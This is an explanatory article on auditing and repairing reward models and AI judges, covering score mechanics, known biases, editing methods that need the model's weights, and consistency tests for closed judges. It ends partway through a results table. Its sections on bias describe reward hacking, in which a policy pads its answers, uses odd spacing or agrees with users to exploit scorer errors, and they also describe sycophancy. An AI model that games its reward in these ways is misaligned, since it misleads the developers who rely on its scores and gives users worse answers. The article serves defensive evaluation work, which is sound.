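# Auditing and Correcting Reward Models and AI Judges Without Access to Their Weights

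## Reward models, AI judges and levels of access

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts to approximate human preference. Developers of language models use reward models because training takes far more judgments than people can supply by hand. Many developers now also use general-purpose language models to judge responses against written criteria. A model used this way is called an AI judge, LLM-as-a-judge or grader. Developers use the scores to train models and to rank finished ones, so a fault in the scorer affects both the trained models and the rankings.

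Many of these scorers are closed models. Users can send text and read the result, but they cannot see or change the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. How much an outsider can learn about a closed scorer, and how much they can correct, depends on the kind of scorer and the access its provider allows.

### How a scalar reward model gets its scores

A scalar reward model returns one number per response. It is usually built from an ordinary language model, which turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a single linear layer that turns the hidden state into a score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* has this structure, with a linear layer that takes the final hidden state of the last token (a word or piece of a word). But this layer produces five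 numbers, for helpfulness and four other attributes.

The training data are mostly comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Nobody writes down a score, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

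$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the model scores the first response 2.0 and the second 0.5. For this gap of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers the first. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.20 if the person picked the first response and 1.70 if they picked the second. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It pushes on the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the person did not pick, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. An unexpected choice therefore pushes about four and a half times as hard as an expected one. After many comparisons, the scores reproduce the patterns in human choices, including those unrelated to quality.

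The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can drift from one prompt to the next. NVIDIA warns that a higher score from its *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* model means a better response to the same prompt, but that scores for different prompts are not comparable. Averaging scores across prompts is therefore a mistake, though an easy one to make.

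Developers use the scores for reinforcement learning, best-of-N sampling and data filtering. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting model. NVIDIA used its 70B reward model this way to tune a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Data filtering scores candidate training examples and discards the low-scoring ones, and NVIDIA offers the 340B model for pipelines that make synthetic training data. The arbitrary zero doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt. It can affect a filter that uses a single cutoff for all prompts, unless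 the scores have a fixed scale, as the 340B model's attribute ratings do (they typically run from 0 to 4).

### How a generative judge differs

A generative judge has no reward head and is instead a language model prompted to assess responses in words and then give a verdict or rating. The prompt usually includes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, while other judges rate a single response. The score-model grader in OpenAI's *Graders* rates a single response, returning a number and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. The steps let the model do some reasoning before it gives a score.

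In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared reward models with rubrics. A reward model learns human preferences on a large scale, but its developers may not understand what it has learned. Anyone can read and edit a rubric, though developers have typically checked it against only a small set of human preferences. The team treated OpenAI's own reward models as black boxes and studied them only through their preferences, so output-only methods are evidently useful even to people who have the weights.

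A user can change a generative judge by rewriting its prompt, while most scalar reward models have no equivalent. The judge's rubric is easy to read, but it only records what someone asked the judge to look for. Tendencies the judge learned in training also affect its verdicts, and the reasons it prints for a verdict may not be the ones that produced it.

### Bias and reward hacking

A bias here is a consistent preference for a feature that does not make the response better. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found one in Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The model often gave the same response a higher score when it had extra spaces between the words. In one batch of prompts about political opinions, the spaces raised the score by 0.91 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a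 response that scores 0.91 higher than another has a 71% chance of being preferred. A generative judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured the spaced-out version in only 22% of pairs. The effect appeared on most but not all conversational topics that called for plain text.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting such errors instead of doing better work. In the simplest case, a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, and a policy trained against it learns to pad. Wang and colleagues list overlong responses among the behaviours that earlier researchers had observed in models optimised this way. OpenAI suggests testing for reward hacking by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, because a policy that has hacked the grader gets high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. A bias can have little effect if people only use the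 scorer to spot-check a few outputs, but it may matter a great deal once a policy has millions of attempts at finding it.

### Five levels of access

How a user can address a bias depends on their level of access to the model. The last three rows of the table are forms of output-only access, in which the user can only send inputs and read scores, verdicts or text.

| Level of access | What the user can measure | What the user can change |
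| --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | Everything the model computes: hidden states, what each part of them adds to the score, how the score responds to small internal changes | Any part of the model, including the reward head; the user can also retrain it |
| Internals run by the provider | Whatever the provider agrees to compute on the hidden states and report back | The model's internal state during an agreed experiment; the live model only if the provider adopts the fix |
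| Scalar scores | The exact score gap between two responses to one prompt | The score after it leaves the model, and which responses to submit |
| Token probabilities | How close a single verdict came to going the other way | The prompt and rubric, and the rule that turns probabilities into a score |
| Verdict and text only | How often a verdict recurs over repeated calls, or survives a change to the input | The prompt and rubric, the number of calls, and any correction applied to the verdicts afterwards |

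Repairs that edit the reward head require the access in the first row, or the access in the second row if the provider cooperates. Providers grant second-row access by special arrangement, mostly to auditors.

The middle rows are only roughly ordered, because scalar scores come from reward models and token probabilities come from generative judges, and the two carry similar information. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a pairwise judge that must answer "A" or "B" has a probability for each. If "A" gets 0.82, the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.82/0.18), is about 1.5, the same gap as in the Bradley-Terry example. Ratings work similarly. A judge that puts 0.6 on "3" and 0.4 on "4" has an expected rating of 3.4, but its printed verdict would most likely be 3.

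Without token probabilities, the user has to estimate the judge's probability of picking an answer by repeating the call. If a judge picks A in 70% of calls, an estimate from twenty calls has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes 84 calls for a single pair. Repeated calls are less necessary for measuring a bias, because the user wants an average over many pairs. Calling the judge once on each of 500 separate pairs gives a win rate with a standard error of at most 2.2 points. Losing token probabilities therefore matters mainly to users who need to know how sure the judge was about a particular case.

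Fine-tuning through a provider's interface does not fit neatly into any row. The customer supplies examples and the provider adjusts the weights, so the customer gets a different judge without seeing the weights. Google's evaluation tools accept either a published model or a tuned one as the judge, according to *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . evaluationMetrics*.

### What the main interfaces expose in late 2026

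Token probabilities have become scarce, mainly because of models that reason before answering. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for log probabilities (the form in which interfaces report token probabilities) whenever reasoning effort is set to anything except "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so their users can have a judge that reasons or one that reports probabilities, but not both at once. A bias measured with reasoning off may shrink or grow with reasoning on.

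Google, by contrast, offered log probabilities for a while. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. A year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models. The reply said that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, but this one matches what the developer saw.

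Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets code written for OpenAI's software call Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log probabilities and the random seed among the fields that the layer ignores. Most unsupported fields raise no error, so an audit script ported from OpenAI to Anthropic may run to the end without returning log probabilities.

Users mostly can't read a judge's reasoning directly. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. The user gets either a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field. Thinking can't be switched off on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a prompt that asks for the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. Anyone who writes a judge prompt for these models should ask for a justification of the verdict, and should not treat the answer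 as a record of the model's reasoning.

Users also have less control over randomness than before. They have long set a judge's temperature, which governs how random its word choices are, to zero in the hope of repeatable verdicts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature and related settings. It also rules out prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply so that the model has to continue with a verdict. OpenAI's rule about reasoning effort covers temperature as well. Repeated calls are then the only way to see how much a verdict varies. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a comparison with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including hidden thinking, costs about 5.6 cents. The 84 calls in the earlier example would cost about $4.70 for a single pair.

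Some providers offer the judge as a service. Google Cloud's *Gen AI evaluation service API* states that most of its model-based metrics use Gemini 2.5 Flash. The service can swap the order of two responses or take several samples per verdict, which Google Cloud's *Configure a judge model* recommends for reducing randomness. Microsoft offers graders on Azure that return either a pass or fail or a number from 0 to 1. OpenAI's graders also return a number, but the score defaults to 0 if the judge's output is not numeric, so a user who reads only the score can mistake a failed call for a terrible answer. The reference for the call that runs a grader, also titled OpenAI's *Graders*, includes separate error flags for refusals and for output that the system could not parse.

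OpenAI plans to shut down its evaluation tools, including their graders, on 30 November 2026. Its graders also work in self-serve fine-tuning, where even active customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The score-model graders ran only on older models, including o3, which OpenAI retires on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it retires on 14 January 2027. According to Microsoft, Azure still listed training against a grader as of June 2026, with o4-mini generally available and GPT-5 by invitation. An audit of a judge built on any of these models applies only to that model, so anyone who switches to a replacement has to repeat the audit.

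The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all involve generative judges. The clearest example of a scalar reward model behind an interface is NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, which is available as a free hosted endpoint. The user sends a question and an answer in the usual chat format, and the server returns pairs of attributes and scores where a chat model would return text. NVIDIA also publishes the model's weights, so a user who starts with only scores can download them and move to the top row of the table.

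## Why editing a reward model requires its weights

Someone with the weights of a scalar reward model can weaken one of its biases without retraining it. Several methods published in 2026 do this by finding a direction in the hidden state associated with the bias and making the score less sensitive to that direction. The arithmetic is short and shows what a user with output-only access lacks.

### HARVE: editing the reward head

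The reward head is a list of weights, w, with one entry for each number in the hidden state. To get a score, the model multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds up the results (the dot product). If x stands for a prompt and response together, and h(x) for their hidden state, the score is

$$r(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Some heads also add a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change w and leave the rest of the model alone. They start from matched pairs, each with a sound response and a "hacked" one that contains a deliberate flaw. The method has four steps:

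1. Score both responses in every pair and keep the pairs where the hacked response scores higher. These are the pairs that fool the model.
2. For each type of flaw, subtract the sound response's hidden state from the hacked one's, average the differences over the fooled pairs, and scale the result to length 1. The result is a direction, v.
3. Combine the directions for several types of flaw. A standard matrix factorisation turns them into perpendicular directions that cover the same space, and these define a matrix P that picks out the part of any vector lying in that space.
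4. Subtract that part from the reward head, with a strength α chosen on separate pairs:

$$w' = w - \alpha P w$$

A user who sees only scores can carry out the first step and then has to stop, because the second needs hidden states.

In a small example, the hidden state has two numbers and the head is w = (2, 1). A good response has the hidden state (0.2, 1.0), so it scores 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.4. A hacked response has the hidden state (1.0, 0.4) and scores 2.4, so the model wrongly ranks it higher. Subtracting the first hidden state from the second gives (0.8, −0.6), which already has length 1, so this is v. With a single direction, Pw is (w·v)v, and here w·v = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. An edit with α = 1 therefore gives the head (1.2, 1.6), and both responses score 1.84. With α = 1.25, the head is (1.0, 1.75), and the good response scores higher, 1.95 to 1.70.

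The tie at α = 1 would occur with any numbers, because the two responses differ only along v, and movement along v no longer changes the edited head's score. A larger α penalizes that movement. Liu and colleagues tried a range of strengths on each of eight reward models and chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, all large enough to impose a penalty.

They tested the edit on RewardHackBench, their own benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 types of flaw. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw. A hacked answer might cite an invented case, leave out one element of a legal test, or drop words such as "likely" and "generally" so that an uncertain conclusion sounds settled. The hacked answers average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so a preference for length can't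 explain much of the result. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether evaluators notice when a response doesn't follow instructions.

Before any editing, the eight models preferred the sound response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but these averages include some very bad results. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, chose the sound response in only 21% of the pairs where the hacked version had its hedges removed. Larger models were not always better, since a 20-billion-parameter model did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

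The team edited each model to correct its handling of the three or four types of legal flaw on which it did worst in the training pairs. Each direction came from an average of about nine pairs that had fooled the model, and some came from only three. The team reports an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted flaws, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuned versions. That average gain doesn't quite match the paper's model-by-model results, which average to about 24 points. Those results also show small losses on the untargeted flaws for three models, although the team writes that all eight improved. Every model still gained at least 15 points on its targeted flaws, which supports the main finding.

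The comparison with fine-tuning deserves less weight. The fine-tuned versions were trained on at most 942 pairs, only 157 of them from RewardHackBench, and the reward head stayed frozen. Training for longer, or training the head too, might have closed some of the gap. The team also didn't train a policy against an edited model, so the results measure how well the edited model ranks prepared pairs, not how well it holds up against a policy that could exploit new errors.

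### Editing the hidden state instead

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, leave the reward head as it is and edit the hidden state on its way there. They call the method mechanistic reward shaping. To find the direction for length, they average the hidden states of long correct answers and of short correct answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This is a difference-of-means probe, p. Whenever the model scores a response, they remove the part of its hidden state that lies along p, an operation called null-space projection:

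$$h'(x) = h(x) - \alpha\,(p \cdot h(x))\,p$$

The score is now w·h′(x) = w·h(x) − α(w·p)(p·h(x)). Editing the head along p gives the same expression. With a linear head, editing the head and editing the final hidden state therefore produce the same scores, as long as the direction and strength are the same.

The teams differ in how they find the direction. Fein and colleagues use all their examples, while HARVE uses only pairs that fool the model. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring the cosine between the direction and the reward head, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged −0.05 with all pairs and +0.24 with fooled pairs. Some of that rise is automatic, because a pair counts as fooled only if moving from the sound response to the hacked one raises the score. The choice still matters because, where the cosine is negative,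 the model already penalizes the flaw on average, and a projection would remove a penalty that should stay. This is less of a problem for a feature like length, which ideally should not affect the score.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a short correct one, a long correct one and an incorrect one. A recent 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI scored the short correct answer above the incorrect one in 81.2% of cases, but the long correct answer above it in only 56.2%. Its developers had trained it on data meant to prevent a preference for long answers, and it had ended up biased against them. After the edit, it scored the short correct answer above the incorrect one in 81.9% of cases and the long correct answer above it in 75.5%.

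An older model, built on DeBERTa, had the usual preference for long answers and chose the long correct answer in 83.7% of cases. After the edit it did so in 46.6%, about the same as for short answers. The edit removed the length bias and showed that the model could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

To test the effect of uncertainty, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding this to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the edit removed nearly all of that penalty. But the edit also weakened some reasonable behaviour. On multiple-choice mathematics questions that it could answer, one Skywork model had always scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one, and after the edit it did so only 59.9% of the time. Results for the position of the right answer in a list were mixed, with a large improvement for the DeBERTa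 model and almost none for some newer ones.

The edited models kept most of their general ability. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the length, position and uncertainty edits were applied together. They also passed a statistical test for being "no worse than before", but the test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the measured loss is more informative than the pass. The length edit also worked in best-of-N selection. When the models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics question, the average correlation between score and length fell in absolute size from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

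### Linear and entangled biases

Fein and colleagues distinguish low-complexity biases, which a linear edit can largely correct, from high-complexity ones, which it can't safely remove because they are entangled with signals the model needs. They put length, uncertainty and position biases in the first group. The second group contains sycophancy and a preference for text that resembles the output of particular language models.

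To check the grouping independently of the repairs, they trained a linear classifier to recognise each feature from the hidden state, removed the direction it found, and trained another. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For length in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly everything a linear method could find. In the smallest Skywork model, an exception, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so a single edit would leave much of the information about length in place.

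Their sycophancy test adds a user's guess to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12", and checks whether the reward model favours a response that agrees. On questions the models could answer correctly without the hint, the models favoured agreement with a wrong guess in 24% to 63% of cases. The team then built a probe from responses that agreed and disagreed with the user, and removed the probe's direction.

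The edit made the AllenAI model worse in both respects on the mathematics questions. Helpful agreement, where the user was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Harmful agreement, where the user was wrong and the model had been right, rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. More often, the edit reduced both kinds of agreement. For one of the Skywork models on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

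A simple explanation for the failure is that agreement deserves a reward only when the user is right. A direction that represents agreement does not depend on whether the user is right, so subtracting it penalises a response as much for confirming a true statement as for confirming a false one. The classifier results are consistent with this explanation. Classifiers trained to tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.77, far below the figures for length.

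### BiasReducer: choosing edits for each dataset

HARVE and mechanistic reward shaping both need someone to decide in advance which flaw to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with HARVE, prepares a set of edits once and then selects among them for each new dataset. The edits cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

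The first stage builds a detector for each attribute. An encoder (a small trained network) compresses hidden-state differences from 53,678 preference pairs into a shorter list of numbers, with one number reserved for each attribute. The number for length, for example, has to track differences in word count between ordinary responses and change in the right direction when a rewrite makes a response longer or shorter.

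The second stage turns each detector into an edit. For an attribute a, the team computes a direction Cₐ from the covariance between the detector's output and the hidden state, which records how much each entry of the hidden state rises and falls with the attribute. The edited head is

$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

Dividing by Cₐ·Cₐ has the same effect as scaling v to length 1, so this edit is the same as HARVE's for a single direction, with λ in place of α. For each attribute, the team picks the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by no more than two percentage points. The team then stores the attribute, its direction and its λ in a bank of edits.

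The gain from an edit depended heavily on how the direction was found. The encoder is paired with a decoder that reconstructs the hidden-state difference and already has a direction for each attribute. Edits along those directions gained only about half a point on each of three benchmarks, compared with 6 to 16 points for the covariance directions. A direction that describes a feature well is evidently not always the best one to remove from the score.

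The last stage takes a new dataset and ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with each one and, separately, by how much the stored edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks. One version of BiasReducer applies only the top edit, and the other combines up to four while keeping to the two-point limit. The new data can be unlabelled because the selection needs no human preferences, and with 100 response pairs it matched the choice made from the full set in 89% of trials. However, it needs the hidden state of every response, so it wouldn't work on a closed model.

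Across five reward models, the version that combines edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The original models averaged 32.8% on it and the edited ones 50.8%, which is about chance. A scorer that always chose the shorter response would get 100%, so the benchmark can't detect an edit that makes a model favor short responses too much. The main safeguard against this is the two-point limit on ordinary preference pairs.

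Liu and colleagues tested their edit in training by using reinforcement learning to train two small policies against RM-Mistral-7B, once with its original reward head and once with the edited one. They then used Claude Sonnet 5 to assess the policies' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
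| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The results are clearest for verbosity. Training against the original head made Qwen3-4B's responses about a fifth longer with hardly any gain in quality, and using the edited head prevented most of the added length. The experiment was small, with one reward model, one AI judge and 80 rounds of training, but this is the only one of the three projects that tested how a repair affects a trained policy.

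The sycophancy column is weak evidence against Fein and colleagues. For Qwen3-4B, the difference is eight responses against four, which could easily be chance. The judge also counted only unwarranted agreement, so a policy that had become less willing to agree even with users who were right would have looked like an improvement. When Liu and colleagues applied only the sycophancy edit to this reward model, accuracy fell slightly on all three benchmarks, so other edits in the combination may have produced the drop in sycophancy.

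### What the scores leave out

With a linear head, all three methods change the score in the same way. For a single direction,

$$r'(x) = w' \cdot h(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,(v \cdot h(x))$$

The new score is the old score minus a correction, which is the product of α, w·v and v·h(x). The user chooses α. The quantity w·v is how much the model rewards the direction v, and it is the same for every response. The quantity v·h(x) is how far a given response lies along v. With several perpendicular directions, the correction is the sum of one such product for each direction.

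Someone with only scores can learn w·v up to an unknown scale factor. In the toy example, the score gap between the hacked and the good response is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0, which equals w·v times the length of the difference between the two hidden states. That length is 1 here, but an outsider can't know that. The unknown scale is a minor obstacle, because the user has to tune the overall strength anyway.

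The factor v·h(x) is the real difficulty. Suppose a third response has the hidden state (0, 2.4). It also scores 2.4.

| Response | Hidden state | Original score | v·h(x) | Score after the edit (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | (0.2, 1.0) | 1.4 | −0.44 | 1.84 |
| Hacked | (1.0, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.56 | 1.84 |
| Third | (0, 2.4) | 2.4 | −1.44 | 3.84 |

An outsider sees only the original scores, which are identical for the hacked response and the third one. Any formula that uses only the score must give both responses the same result, whether it caps high scores, rescales them or applies a nonlinear function to them. The edit puts the two responses two points apart, so no such formula can reproduce it.

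A user without the weights cannot edit the scores because they lack the model's hidden states. If a provider returned the hidden state along with each score, the user could work out w by solving linear equations, then compute every edited score on their own machine without changing the provider's copy. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the HARVE tests have 4,096 numbers in their hidden states, so a little over 4,000 sufficiently varied responses would be enough to find w. In practice, the interfaces described earlier do not return hidden states, and people get them by running the model themselves, which requires its weights.

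An outsider must therefore replace v·h(x) with a feature measured from the text, such as word count, and subtract a multiple of that feature from the score, as "Correcting scores after the model has given them" explains. This can work well when the feature is easy to count and is what the model responds to. Even for length, however, it is not equivalent to an internal edit. In the best-of-64 test on mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues brought the correlation down to 0.007, while an earlier length correction by Huang and colleagues left it at 0.096.

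A simple text feature would probably do very little to correct the flaws in RewardHackBench. Liu and colleagues estimated a general style direction from the difference between long and short sound answers. It overlapped with the hacking directions (average cosine 0.40), but its correlation with the difference in length between hacked and sound answers was only 0.20. Removing just the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 0.8 points, while removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7. Someone without access to the weights would need a measurement that detects an invented citation or a missing legal element, which is close to the reward model's own task.

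Sycophancy is also hard to correct without the weights. A fixed penalty for agreeing with the user has the same defect as the linear edit, because it applies whether or not the user is right. A text-based correction would also have to check whether the user's claim is true.

### Deeper edits and generative judges

Some repairs change the model's computation before the final hidden state, so even a copy of that state would not be enough to make them. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets the preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Other researchers had already trained these autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the base of all six reward models in the main test. *SteerRM* compares 500 formatted responses with plain versions of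 the same text, picks the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to formatting, and sets them to zero while the model runs.

The edit raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by 7.3 points on average. The formatting features were mostly in layers 1 to 3. Later layers transform the edited state nonlinearly, so the formula above no longer gives the change in score, and finding it requires running the model with the edit in place.

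Liu and colleagues write that HARVE "does not directly cover closed-source reward models or generative pairwise evaluators". Closed-source models are a problem because their weights are unavailable. Access to the weights would not help with a generative judge, because its last layer has a separate list of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and a verdict is a token like any other.

A pairwise judge that answers "A" or "B" has something like a reward head. Subtracting the weights for "B" from the weights for "A" gives a vector whose dot product with the hidden state is the log odds of "A" over "B". But this vector distinguishes the two letters, and the letter assigned to the longer or more flattering response changes from pair to pair. Editing the vector would also change how the model uses those letters in other contexts. If the judge reasons before it answers, a bias may already have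 shaped that reasoning.

People who want to repair a generative judge from the inside therefore change its activations, the hidden states in its intermediate layers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, asked judges to rate answers from 1 to 10 and added irrelevant cues, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 or a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. They compared activations with and without the cue to find a direction v, then altered one layer during the computation and let the remaining layers run as usual:

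$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α made the judge score clean answers as though the cue were there, and a negative α made it score answers with the cue much as it had scored the clean ones. Random directions of the same size moved the scores about a tenth as much, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model.

The team measured the biases of seven judges, including the closed models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, but steered only three open-weight ones: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Steering requires reading and overwriting the hidden state during a computation, which no prompt can do. A user of a closed judge could steer an open copy, but the copy is a separate model with its own errors (see "Open copies and arranged access to internals").

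Xu and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the judge's hidden activations to flag cases where a cue would lower the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a predictor that used only the text. An outsider auditing a closed judge can use only a text-based predictor, and so should expect to miss more unreliable verdicts or raise more false alarms.

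## Checking whether a closed judge agrees with itself

The easiest tests of a closed judge compare its verdicts with each other. They need no human labels or rewritten responses, so an auditor can run them first, on whatever prompts and responses are available. A judge that fails them is unreliable regardless of how people would rate the same responses, but one that passes can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would give the same verdict whenever a comparison was repeated or the responses were reordered, and its verdicts would never contradict each other, but an auditor would learn nothing about quality from them.

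Most of the tests apply only to generative judges. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so users have no response order to swap and the scores cannot form a cycle. It does no random sampling, so a repeated call should return almost exactly the same number. Users still need to watch for changes made by the provider.

### Repeat noise

An auditor should first record the dated version of the model, the full prompt, the reasoning effort and any other settings. For an open-weight model that another company hosts, they should also record the numerical precision, because hosts often compress models to save money. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation holds only for the build tested.

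The next step is to send the same call repeatedly. If the judge picks response X in 43 of 50 calls, its flip rate for that pair, the share of calls that went against the majority, is 14%. Two such calls disagree with each other 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, made 50 calls for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. A minority of pairs produced most of the flips, and 28% of tasks had flip rates above 20%. Yagubyan paired responses of similar quality, which makes flips more likely. The study also randomised the order of the responses, so its figures mix noise with order effects. An auditor who wants to measure noise alone would need to keep the order fixed.

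A majority vote over repeated calls reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's data, 11 calls reproduced the 50-call majority 95% of the time on average, and the noisiest tasks needed 15. A pair that splits 26 to 24 is better reported as too close to call, because its majority is hardly worth reproducing.

Setting the temperature to zero also helps, on models that still allow it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, to the temperature of 0.7 used in its main runs. Some noise can remain at zero because of rounding in the provider's hardware. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns about response caching, which can make a noisy judge look perfectly repeatable because the service stores an answer and returns it for an identical query.

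Consistent scores are weak evidence of a judge's quality. In the essay study, nine of twelve judges met a common standard of reliability with a single score per essay. But on three of the four sets of essays, even the best judge's errors were larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters. Averaging more scores from such a judge reduces the noise but not the bias. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) likewise found that more accurate judges were not always more consistent.

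### Order bias

A pairwise judge may favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. To measure this, the auditor has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the judge does this for 1,000 pairs:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Judgments won by the first position | Judgments won by the second position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same response wins both times | 700 | 700 | 700 |
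| First position wins both times | 240 | 480 | 0 |
| Second position wins both times | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,180 | 820 |

The judge picks the first response in 1,180 of 2,000 judgments, or 59%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. If one of two equally good models always came first, it would appear to win 59 to 41.

Some of the 300 inconsistent pairs would have changed on a repeat in the same order. But noise alone is as likely to produce two wins for the first position as two for the second, so it would split the 300 about evenly. The imbalance of 240 to 60 is the evidence of order bias. If the judge may declare ties, the auditor should leave them out of the percentage or count each as half a win for each position. Otherwise, frequent ties pull the first position's share below 50%, which looks like a bias towards the second.

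Published rates vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping changed 25% of verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asks judges to compare responses containing advertising, eight judges averaged 31%. The best recent models do much better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 17 judges for repeat noise and order effects, at temperature zero and with reasoning off or minimal where possible. The table gives some of its results on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers. Repeat reliability is a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

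| Judge | Repeat reliability | Verdicts changed by swapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
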